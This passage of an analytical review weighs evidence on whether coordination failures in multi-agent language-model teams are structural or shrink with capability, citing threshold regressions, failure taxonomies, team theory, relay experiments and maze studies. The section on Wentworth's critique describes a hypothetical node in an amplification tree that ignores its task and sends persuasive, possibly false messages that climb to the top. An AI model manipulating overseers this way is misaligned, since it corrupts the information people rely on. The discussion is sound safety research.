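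The solo baseline's own effect is one term that does survive the correction, and Kim and colleagues present it as the best-supported evidence for the threshold. The effect is positive, meaning that configurations score higher where a single agent scores higher, but this doesn't show that a team's advantage shrinks.

The better evidence comes from a check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with eight models on each. In 15 of 16 cases (94%), the threshold correctly predicted whether the best of the four kinds of team would beat the single agent. The published scores suggest that the miss was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 65% alone and 70% as a decentralised team.

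The evidence that teams stop helping strong agents is better than the evidence that they help weak ones. Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams favours teams, yet even the best team did worse in six of the seven cases above the threshold. Below the threshold, the same choice makes it too easy for a team to come out ahead. Each case had only 20 tasks, and in three of the nine cases below the threshold the best team won by a single task. If we count only centralised teams, the six of those cases on Terminal-Bench split into two gains, two ties and two losses.

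The regression predicts scores only moderately well, explaining about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version with only the general index, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measurements of team behaviour add very little. Replacing the index with each model's average solo score raises the full version's R² to 0.413. Kim and colleagues report that the regression identifies the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations. But when they tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best.

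Several claims are weaker in the published article than in the preprint. The preprint used 180 configurations from four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.513 and a coefficient of −0.408, compared with −0.236 in the later analysis. It also claimed an R² of 0.89 for benchmarks left out entirely, whereas the expanded version says that absolute scores on a new kind of task are hard to predict. The 45% threshold and the 87% figure stayed the same. The two added benchmarks are among the 260 configurations, but they still test the threshold fairly because the preprint stated it before they were added. The published abstract calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

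### How Kim and colleagues measured error amplification

The preprint reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Kim and Liu described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent teams can't have failed 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents failed 53% of the time on average and even doubling that would exceed 100%.

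The expanded version separates two measures. Task-level amplification, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's (the last row of the worked example), was about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which estimates from the tokens in the logs how much extra work came from coordination failures.

Neither figure shows whether stronger models amplify errors less, because Kim and colleagues calculated one trace-level value for each kind of team and used it for every model and benchmark. They found that kinds of team with more amplification compare worse where the solo baseline is high, and this result held after the correction for shared benchmarks (p = 0.030). But this is a difference between team structures, and it doesn't show how any one structure changes as its models improve.

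### A test with customers

On all six benchmarks, the agents work without a user. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and must follow a written policy. In the phone company tasks, the customer must also change settings on their own device.

Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a policy advisor, and a database agent, which was the only one that could use the tools. They allowed the team four times as many tokens as the 75th percentile of the single agent's output. They published their plan before the main runs and logged every change to it.

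Across the 12 combinations of model and domain in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95% interval 12 to 44). The 45% rule predicted a benefit in two of them, because the single agent scored 33% and 34%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent and wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's airline team scored 10 points higher than the single agent when the benchmark's default model played the customer, but only matched it with the simulator used everywhere else.

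The team had a serious design fault, because the orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the tools. It often ordered actions that didn't exist or gave details in the wrong form. Of the orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written. The designers built in this mis-delegation, so it is little evidence of what the models could do with better instructions. Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the descriptions, and in a small trial the agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, but they didn't repeat the full experiment.

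It is unclear whether the team's disadvantage grows with capability. The estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which includes zero. Comparisons within model families on the telephone tasks show why. The coordination gap fell from 13 points for GPT-5 nano to 11 for GPT-5 mini, and the ratio gap fell from 41% to 15%. But the coordination gap rose from 22 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 81 for the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 91% alone and 11% as a team.

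Some of that 81-point gap comes from how Yang and Shi matched compute. Gemini 3 Flash wrote little when it worked alone, so its team got a low compute limit and ran out in 68% of the conversations. The team solved only a third of the conversations it finished, so the limit wasn't the only problem. But under this rule, a model that learns to do a task more concisely will leave its team less compute, and its coordination gap may grow for that reason alone.

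### Debates and moving thresholds

A simple model of debate in PACE gives a reason to doubt any fixed threshold. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Another round lowers average accuracy if it is already above a / (a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, this threshold is 75%. If a is 10% and b is 30%, it's 25%. A good outside check that rejects wrong changes brings b close to zero, which raises the threshold to nearly 100%.

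Real agents won't have constant probabilities like these. Still, the probability model suggests that 45% is an average over particular tasks and team designs, and that capability could raise or lower the threshold. Stronger models might be harder to talk out of a right answer, but they might also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

PACE used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions that every agent could see in full, a debate among five copies scored 56.7% and voting using the same amount of compute scored about 58.1%, a difference well within the noise. But all five agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of cases after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

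In another task, five agents had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw four shared criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. The agents scored 18.2% when they debated. Agents with the same partial views scored 1.0% when they only voted, at nearly the same cost, so debating seems to have added 17 points. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%, which puts the coordination gap between it and the debating team at 74 points.

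Even the 17-point gain probably didn't come from sharing evidence. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about different questions, the score rose to 24.8%, about the level expected from guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. In exploratory runs, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a larger model trained to reason at length, scored 100% with all the evidence and 0% with split evidence. Two small models are too few to show a trend, but the one that was more capable as a single agent had the larger gap.

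### Less left to gain

Kim and colleagues' results for centralised teams on SWE-bench Verified show how failures and team advantage can fall together.

| Model | Solo | Centralised team | Team failures | Team advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 35% | 65% | +30 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 50% | 50% | +10 points |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 40% | −5 points |

Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so the individual differences are unreliable. The team's score rose at each step, but the single agent's rose faster. A team could gain at most 95 points over a single GPT-5 nano agent, but only 35 over a single GPT-5 agent.

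Team advantage is what a team gains from extra attempts, checking and parallel work, minus what it loses to coordination failures. The fall from +30 to −5 could have happened because the coordination loss stayed at 10 points while the benefits fell from 40 points to 5. It could equally have happened because the loss shrank from 20 points to 5 while the benefits fell from 50 points to zero. A falling team advantage is a good reason to use a single agent, but it doesn't show that coordination got worse.

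Gao and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing results task by task. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, single agents and teams both solved more tasks, but the share of tasks that only the single agent solved stayed about the same. Some of those results were due to luck. In other cases, they found that the team had lost information it already had. In one mathematics debate, an agent proposed the correct answer, 55. A summariser reported only that the solvers' results were inconsistent, and in the next round the same agent answered 28.

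If losses like this one persist while the single agent improves, they would show up in the coordination gap. *The Collaboration Tax* measures this gap when information is split among agents, and CooperBench measures it for pairs of coding agents.

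## The argument that the failures are structural

People who call coordination failures structural may mean any of three things:

- Changing a team's design changes how often it fails, even if the model stays the same.
- A team whose members each hold part of the information can't do better than the best possible solver that holds all of it.
- There is a structural floor, meaning a coordination gap that no increase in model capability would remove.

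The failures would be permanent only if a team's structure set a minimum failure rate that better models could not lower. Design can matter a great deal even if better models also help, and a team that can't outperform the best fully informed solver may still match it.

### The conjecture about better models

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove all the failures in MAST. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

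1. Organisations of capable people can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.
2. Good design principles can prevent such failures.
3. Many failures in agent teams come from poor organisation and coordination rather than the limits of individual agents.
4. Changing a team's design, with the same model, raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points.

The conjecture is fairly modest, because it would be true even if only one of the 14 failure modes survived. Cemri and colleagues also write that high reliability may require better models as well as better organisation, and they don't claim that there is a structural floor.

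The weakest premise is that the failures come from organisation rather than from the agents. Cemri and colleagues give the example of asking ChatDev, a simulated software company, for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day. ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When the request ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev used one anyway and made new errors. Cemri and colleagues blame how ChatDev is designed to interpret instructions. But GPT-4o might have made the same mistake alone, and they don't report giving it the task.

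Their explanation of why agents fail to share information also suggests that the failures depend partly on capability. Agents withheld or ignored information even when they belonged to the same framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language, so a better message format would not be enough. Cemri and colleagues think the agents lack "theory of mind", meaning they don't work out what their teammates need to know, and suggest training models to do this. If they are right, the failures should fade in models that acquire the ability, although general improvements might not produce it.

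Another comparison in the paper keeps the team design the same and changes the questions. In a two-agent mathematics team built with the AG2 framework, "system design issues" appeared 0.53 times per run on school mathematics, 1.06 times on general exam questions and 1.19 times on olympiad problems. If the design alone caused these issues, they should not become twice as common when the questions get harder. Inter-agent misalignment showed no such pattern (1.33, 1.01 and 1.21). The comparison is weak evidence, because the paper's text gives GPT-4o as the model for all the runs, while its list of traces gives a different model for each set of questions.

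### What changing the design did

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev. First, they changed the prompts. ChatDev's chief product officer had sometimes ended discussions before the chief executive agreed, so the new prompts let only the more senior agent end a discussion. The prompts also told reviewers to look for unusual cases specific to the task. Second, they changed the structure so that work could go back for revision, where before it had gone through a fixed sequence of phases once. Revision continued until the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, up to a maximum number of rounds.

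They also changed the mathematics team, in which a student agent worked with an assistant that could run code. One change was a longer prompt with an instruction to do a step-by-step check before the final answer. Another was a new structure with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, in which only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Team and tasks | Original | New prompts | New structure |
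|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| Mathematics team, GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| Mathematics team, GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

ChatDev's gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points amount to three and five more tasks out of 32. If we treat the runs as independent, even the larger gain is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. The new structure also let the team do more rounds of work, and a single agent might have improved as much with the same extra compute. Cemri and colleagues themselves say that these gains are not substantial and that ChatDev needs more thorough changes.

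The mathematics results are more reliable because they come from 200 problems and six repetitions. But a prompt that asks for a clear method and a check of the answer would probably help a single agent too. The new structure's effect also depended on the model. It raised GPT-4o's score by 4.6 points but GPT-4's by less than one, although the two models had started almost level. Cemri and colleagues could not distinguish GPT-4's gain from chance.

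Differences between whole frameworks are larger. On the same 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer system design and inter-agent misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT benefits from written procedures for each role, while ChatDev benefits from separate phases for testing and review.

### Why design and capability can both matter

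Suppose a team's design determines how many times agents hand work to one another, and the model's capability determines the chance of a mistake at each handoff. With 20 handoffs and a 1% chance of a mistake at each, 18% of runs will contain at least one mistake. A design with five handoffs reduces that to 5%. Keeping the original design but using a better model, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake, reduces it to 2%. Comparing only the two designs would correctly show that design matters, but not how much the model matters.

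To separate the two, we need results for several models in several designs. Cemri and colleagues have a small set of these in their 400 traces from open models, which include 100 runs of each framework, ChatDev and MetaGPT, with CodeLlama-7b and 100 with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Failures per 100 runs | ChatDev: CodeLlama, Qwen | MetaGPT: CodeLlama, Qwen |
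|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 361, 230 | 304, 51 |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 279, 34 | 139, 32 |
| Task verification | 161, 29 | 137, 130 |

Inter-agent misalignment was 88% lower in ChatDev and 77% lower in MetaGPT with Qwen, the stronger model, than with CodeLlama. Derailment fell from 76 runs to 9 in ChatDev and from 57 to none in MetaGPT, and ignored input fell from 42 runs to 2 in ChatDev. The choice of framework made a large difference for CodeLlama, which had half as many inter-agent misalignment failures in MetaGPT as in ChatDev, but Qwen had almost the same number in both.

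Some failures persisted in ChatDev with both models. Agents repeated steps in 97 runs with CodeLlama and 96 with Qwen, and failed to recognise when to stop in 97 and 94. In MetaGPT, repeated steps fell from 99 runs with CodeLlama to 35 with Qwen, and failures to recognise when to stop fell from 76 to 3. Something in ChatDev's design seems to produce these failures with either model. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a better model can't always make up for a bad design, but it doesn't show that the failures would persist after a much larger increase in capability. The MetaGPT results also show that they aren't an unavoidable result of dividing the work.

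MetaGPT's verification failures also hardly changed overall. With Qwen, its agents skipped or botched fewer checks, but they ended the work too early in 47 runs, compared with 26 with CodeLlama.

These comparisons have serious limits. Both models are weak by current standards, they come from different companies, and they differ greatly in size. Cemri and colleagues also give no solo scores for them, so a coordination gap cannot be calculated, and the fall in failures could come partly from Qwen being a better programmer.

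The comparison of GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model, is even less informative about progress. GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures in MetaGPT and fewer inter-agent failures. But the models come from different companies, so we can't infer from the result whether an older model coordinates better than its own successor. GPT-4o also did better on the tasks overall, and MetaGPT's prompts may suit it.

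### What team theory proves

*The Collaboration Tax* supports the claim about divided information with the mathematical theory of teams, which the economist Jakob Marschak set out in 1955. In this theory, a team is a group whose members share one goal but have different information. Such a team may do worse than one fully informed person even though nobody in it is selfish.

Let x be a complete task, and let v₁(x) and v₂(x) be the parts that two agents see. The agents exchange messages and produce an answer, which receives a score between 0 and 1. In its appendix, *The Collaboration Tax* proves that the best possible solver with access to x scores at least as well on average as the pair, a result it calls information dominance. The proof has three steps:

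1. The pair's answer, including any randomness in it, depends only on v₁(x) and v₂(x).
2. Anyone who has x also has v₁(x) and v₂(x), and could in principle simulate both agents and their whole conversation. This would produce the same answers with the same probabilities.
3. The best possible solver must do at least as well as that simulation, because the simulation is one of the methods available to it.

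The coordination gap is therefore at least zero if the single solver is the best possible one. Language models aren't the best possible solvers, so the result doesn't guarantee that a pair will never beat one agent with all the information. On constraint puzzles, two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents did slightly better than one, as did two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents. The best possible solver also has unlimited computation, whereas a real team may beat a single agent because it makes more attempts or checks its work more often.

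Information dominance also allows a gap of zero. If one agent sends everything it knows in a form the other can understand, the recipient has the complete task and can do whatever a single solver could. *The Collaboration Tax* makes this harder by using tasks that agents can describe in several ways. For example, two agents with halves of a maze may count rows from different corners and must notice this before they combine their maps, though a capable pair could still do so. The theorem rules out a negative gap for an ideal solver, but it leaves open whether a real team's gap can shrink to zero.

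### What could create a structural floor

A strict limit on messages can create a structural failure. Suppose an orchestrator has 20 yes-or-no facts about a job, and none of them can be predicted from the others. A subagent will need one of these facts, but the orchestrator can't determine which. It can send only ten yes-or-no signals, and the subagent can't reply.

There are 2²⁰ possible sets of facts, or about a million, but only 2¹⁰ possible messages, or 1,024, so some different sets must lead to the same message. Two such sets differ on at least one fact, and if the subagent needs that fact, it will give the same answer for both and be wrong for one. One agent with all 20 facts would always be right. If the orchestrator instead sends ten of the facts and the subagent guesses the rest, the subagent will be right 75% of the time. A better code could improve on that, but no code could reach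 100%, however capable the agents were.

This floor comes from the rules of communication and would disappear if they changed. If the subagent could ask a question, it would need only five signals to name the fact it wanted, and the orchestrator could answer with one. Most language-model agents can send far longer messages than those in this example, and many can ask questions.

The pairs of agents in *The Collaboration Tax* could exchange up to 50 messages. The paper conjectures that this limit explains part of the gap that remained after the agents received better instructions. That seems unlikely for the smaller puzzles, such as a maze on a seven-by-seven grid, because half of the maze fits easily into one message.

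Limited context is a less straightforward reason to expect a floor. If a task involves more text than any agent can read at once, no agent can have all the information, so there is no solo baseline, and dividing the work may be the only way to do it. Whether better models would remove the problem depends partly on whether a longer context counts as an increase in capability. The designers of an amplification tree might also deliberately limit each node's context or working time, and that limit would still apply to more capable nodes.

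A more plausible source of a floor is work in which no one can tell what matters to a subtask without understanding the whole. In a debate about dividing up problems, an engineer described product design as this kind of work. He often sketched algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and worked out what users needed, even though he wasn't the best person for each job. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away because users didn't need what the team had assumed. He thought ten people could design a better product than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the whole. He expected a hundred people with a tenth of the time each to fail.

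If he is right, teams face a trade-off. Sharing almost everything could reduce the coordination gap to zero, but then each member has to take in most of the task. If they share little, they miss connections between the parts. More capable agents should do better either way, because they can absorb more and are better at guessing what a colleague needs. The hardest case for them is when an agent needs a crucial fact but nothing in its context suggests asking about it, and the colleague who has the fact can't tell that it matters.

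### Able people who still fail

Cemri and colleagues cite research on organisations as evidence that even groups of capable people can fail, which suggests that agent teams don't fail only because their members aren't capable enough. They cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about high-risk technologies, on catastrophic failures. They also cite work by Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin on high-reliability organisations to support the claim that good design can prevent such failures.

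Research on human teams shows that capable members are not enough to prevent coordination failures. It can't show what would happen if the members became far more capable, because human abilities don't change that much. If good design can prevent the failures, they are not an inevitable result of dividing the work.

The research organisation Ought ran experiments closer to an amplification tree to study factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can solve complex problems by breaking them into subtasks that others can do without knowing the wider context. In late 2018, programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code left by previous players before passing them to someone new to the problem. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

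The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so many problems got too little work for a fair test. The players were also new to this way of working, and the researchers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

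The longest relay, in which 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem, is more telling. They made substantial progress, but one line in an early version of the code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program within ten minutes.

One participant in *Solving math problems by relay* recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Turns went best when the job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, didn't require understanding the whole problem. Part of the difficulty was human reading speed, and a language model can read ten pages in seconds. But faster reading helps less with finding a self-contained next step, because someone first has to understand the problem well enough to divide it.

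Ought later tested whether people could evaluate an argument in pieces. It hoped that an argument for a false claim would contain at least one implausible step, which someone could spot without following the whole argument. Ought (2020) found that participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they had no supporting argument to examine, but did better than chance with one or two levels of supporting argument. However, they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* calls the method brittle even for arguments with one to five steps. Ought expected larger argument trees, more types of evidence and different guidelines to improve the results.

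### Wentworth's case against dividing problems

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks the relay's failure was predictable. In a post he called an uncharitable rant, he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that it would fail for much the same reasons as real ones. He thinks most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but that their organisations still work badly because good coordination is scarce, and so are good ways for people with different knowledge to work together.

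One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one. He doesn't measure this coordination gap between people, but he notes that businesses have had strong financial reasons to close such gaps for centuries and still have no general solution.

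Wentworth accepts that people can divide some work well, as in production lines and competitive markets. He objects that an amplification tree must divide nearly every problem it meets, including subproblems, and that one it can't divide may ruin the result. He had also heard from a participant in the relay that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

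He also described a failure that could get worse as the tree grows. Suppose a node far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each node above may pass it on, whether or not it is true. An enormous tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that nodes are most inclined to repeat will reach the top. This could happen even if every node is honest. More capable nodes might be better at recognising such messages, but they might also write more persuasive ones.

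Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that this argument relies too heavily on human institutions. The members of real organisations have different interests, and economic theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly depend on those differences. The nodes of HCH would have the same values, and the tree could freely add coordinators. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems.

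An example from the same debate supports him on this point. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of housemates spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do, although they trusted one another. They saved much of that time by charging everyone a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Nobody had known how much an activity mattered to someone else, and the price gave them a quick way to find out. So people with shared goals still need to exchange information, but a better arrangement can make this take much less time.

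Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, had predicted that the relay would go badly with ten-minute turns, and said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He saw another difference between amplification trees and bureaucracies in that the nodes of a tree could be models trained to do the task, without the other desires a person has. Designers could also work out detailed procedures for dividing and reporting work once and give them to every node, whereas an organisation has to teach its procedures to each new employee. He thought that, on the same budget, designers could therefore use much more elaborate procedures than any human organisation.

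Wentworth accepted the point about procedures. He thought that if the case for amplification trees depended on it, their supporters should make it central to their proposals and start testing such procedures on people.

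## Combining information that is split between agents

In team theory, two agents who each have half of a puzzle can do as well as one agent who has all of it. Two studies have measured how close real pairs come to this. They used puzzles that many models can easily solve alone, so a pair's failures are more likely to come from dividing the puzzle than from the puzzle itself. These studies provide the best evidence that coordination failures shrink as models improve.

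### Mazes with half the map hidden

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a text map with question marks in place of about half the cells. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns to get from the start to the goal, and both had to agree to each step. Nobody told them how to describe positions or what information to send.

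Single agents solved the same kind of maze in two forms, once with a complete map and once with both half-maps. The second form shows how hard it is to merge the maps when the agent doesn't have to talk to a partner.

GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and extracted the route. If the shortest route has *a* steps and *b* steps remain from the last valid position, the score is (*a* − *b*) / *a*. A pair that walks into a wall two steps from the end of an eight-step route scores 0.75.

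About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the complete map. About a third of the models did significantly worse alone with both half-maps, and almost all of them did significantly worse in pairs. The table gives some results for pairs made up of two copies of the same model. "Distilled" here means the developer trained the model to imitate a larger one.

| Model | Distilled? | Average score in pairs | Mazes solved in pairs |
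|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 0.99 | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 0.86 | 67% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 0.38 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.84 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 0.76 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | 0.36 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 0.85 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 0.48 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Probably not | 0.41 | 1% |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok 3 | No | 0.41 | 13% |
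| Grok 3 mini | Probably not | 0.90 | 82% |

Larger models made better pairs in the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families. The clear exception is Grok 3, which did far worse than Grok 3 mini. This may be because Grok 3 mini reasons at length before it answers, and models that do this tended to do better. Claude Sonnet 4's score is probably too low, because its pairs sometimes split up to explore separately and the grading program couldn't follow them.

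Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) suspect that distillation damages the ability to collaborate. In the abstract of the first version of *The Collaboration Gap*, they warned that small distilled models that solve mazes well alone may fail almost completely in some pairings. But distilled models are also smaller, so the effect of distillation is hard to separate from that of size. GPT-5 mini, which is distilled, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which isn't. Claude Haiku 3.5 probably isn't distilled, yet it solved almost nothing.

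GPT-5's result matters most for the question of a structural floor. When the researchers checked the 3% of mazes its pairs had apparently failed, they found the grading program had misread the route. A structural floor can't be higher than the smallest gap any model shows, so mazes of this size have no floor large enough to detect.

GPT-5's pairs lost almost no performance when Davidson and colleagues also tried grids of eight by eight and ten by ten, which makes a ceiling effect less likely. Pairs of o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model), GPT-5 mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro got considerably worse. A single o3 agent still did very well when given both half-maps of a twelve-by-twelve maze, so the gap between o3 working alone and in pairs grew with the size of the maze.

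### How a good pair begins

The stronger pairs usually began by agreeing on how to describe the maze. In one conversation, o3 first wrote out its map cell by cell, numbering rows and columns from the top left, then asked about particular hidden cells and its partner's position. In another, GPT-4.1 mini first explained that question marks were hidden cells and said it could move right. It asked what its partner could see but proposed no coordinates.

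Sending the whole map isn't always enough. Two Grok 3 agents exchanged their full maps, but one wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in both orders, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first agreed, although its own map showed an open path there.

To see how common this pattern was, Davidson and colleagues had language models label about 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings for whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Pairings that did more of this scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). Conversations in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for the rest, but planning ahead didn't help agents that hadn't first shared their information. These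 are correlations, and stronger models do more of all these things, so the behaviors themselves may not explain the higher scores.

An experiment called relay inference gives better evidence that the opening matters. In its shortest version, o3 sent the first message to a weaker model, the weaker model replied, and a second copy of the weaker model then took o3's place. That single message substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It set up a coordinate system that the weaker models could follow but tended not to set up themselves. It couldn't have given away the full route, because o3 had seen only half the map.

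The later o3 joined the weaker models' conversation, the less it helped. One reason may be that agents copy each other's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 also went one step at a time and never wrote out its map. The pair averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

Stronger agents disagree less about some things and more about others. In conversations with some disagreement, a strong first speaker lowered the odds of a dispute over facts, such as whether a cell was a wall, by about 40%. But the odds of a dispute over strategy or the meaning of the coordinates were about 60% higher when the second speaker was strong. Such disputes can be useful, since the Grok 3 agents might have done better if one of them had objected.

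### The same test on 32 puzzles

*The Collaboration Tax* extended the design to 32 tasks and 11 models, with 50 runs for each combination of model and task. The tasks are spatial puzzles, which mostly involve finding a route; relational puzzles, which involve networks such as family trees; and constraint puzzles, which include timetables and seating plans. As with the mazes, either one agent received the whole puzzle, one agent received both halves, or two copies of the same model received one half each.

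| Family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent lost only 3 to 5 points out of 100 when it had to merge the halves. Pairs that had to merge them through conversation lost another 10 to 27 points. This is good evidence that the pairs' main difficulty was communication, because the single agent had the same material as the pair.

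Scoring explains part of the difference between the families. Most spatial tasks give credit only for the steps before the first mistake, so a team that makes an early error scores almost nothing. A seating plan or a timetable can still get most of the marks with a few people or meetings in the wrong place.

### One failed conversation

*The Collaboration Tax* divides a good conversation into four stages. The agents should make only claims that come from one of their views, ask for specific facts they lack, combine the two views explicitly, and redo the working before they accept an answer.

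A conversation between two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro about a seven-by-seven maze shows how a pair can miss most of these:

1. **Claims.** The first agent described its own map, gave its position as the top left corner and proposed a move to the right. It invented nothing, so this stage went well.
2. **Questions.** It then asked what its partner could see. This was a vague question, and the second agent ignored it and just repeated the proposed move.
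3. **Combination.** The first agent agreed to the move and again asked what its partner could see. Neither agent ever wrote down a combined map or planned beyond the first step.
4. **Checking.** The second agent replied with the code word for reaching the goal, which ended the game. Its partner had no chance to object, and there was no route to check.

The pair scored 0.083. The second agent's silence is a clear case of ignored input, and the conversation ended after four of a possible 100 messages.

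Pairs can also fail at the first stage and get the rest right. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed the walls on its map with rows and columns swapped. Its partner asked a question, and the agents built a combined map and checked their route step by step, but they checked it against walls that weren't there. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o mini agents with six clues each took turns announcing one clue per message and stopped after seven messages, too few to share all 12 clues. They got one of the 12 answers right.

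An automated judge found at least one stage missing in 87% of the failed conversations and all four missing in 22%. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on the first three stages, but less well on the fourth, checking. In the other 13% of failures no stage was missing, so a pair can apparently complete all four and still get the answer wrong.

### Whether the gap falls with capability

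*The Collaboration Tax* claims that the gap falls steadily with capability, without exception, across the 11 models. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score in pairs. For the two strong models with published overall scores, the loss was much smaller:

| Model | Alone | In pairs | Coordination gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 6 points | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.945 | 0.869 | 8 points | 8% |

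However, the claim that the gap falls steadily with capability is circular. The chart that supports it ranks the 11 models by their average gap and has no separate measure of capability, so the gap would fall steadily across the chart whether or not capability mattered. The paper also fits a regression that gives each model its own constant, and interprets the constants as capability. The constants show that some models lose more than others, but not that capability is the reason.

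The weaker claim that the strongest models lose much less than the weakest is probably true. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are clearly more capable than GPT-4.1 nano, whose pairs averaged only 0.35, and the three models with the largest gaps come from different families. The maze results also support this claim, because there we can rank models by their developers' size tiers instead of by the gap, although Grok 3 is an exception to this ranking.

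Low solo scores make the weak models' results harder to interpret. The designers wanted puzzles that any single agent would nearly always solve, but GPT-4o mini scored only 0.58 alone. Some of its pairs' failures may therefore be ordinary mistakes that do more harm in a long conversation.

Among the most capable models, the trend depends on whether the coordination gap is measured in points or as a ratio. GPT-5 fell short of a perfect score by 0.6 points alone and 6.8 in pairs, a gap of 6.2 points and a ratio of about 11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short by 5.5 points alone and 13.1 in pairs, a gap of 7.6 points and a ratio of 2.4. GPT-5 therefore lost fewer points when working in pairs, although its shortfall grew by a larger factor.

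Some of GPT-5's remaining 6-point gap may be measurement error. *The Collaboration Tax* used GPT-4o mini, a weak model, to extract the answers from the transcripts. The maze study used the stronger GPT-4.1 for this, and the conversations it misread were successful ones by GPT-5. If GPT-4o mini made similar mistakes, the real gap is smaller. Either way, these puzzles could show little about models stronger than GPT-5, because GPT-5 has left them almost no room to improve.

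### Pairs of unequal models

*The Collaboration Tax* also paired GPT-4.1 nano with three stronger models. If both agents affected the score equally, a mixed pair should score about halfway between what each model scores when paired with a copy of itself.

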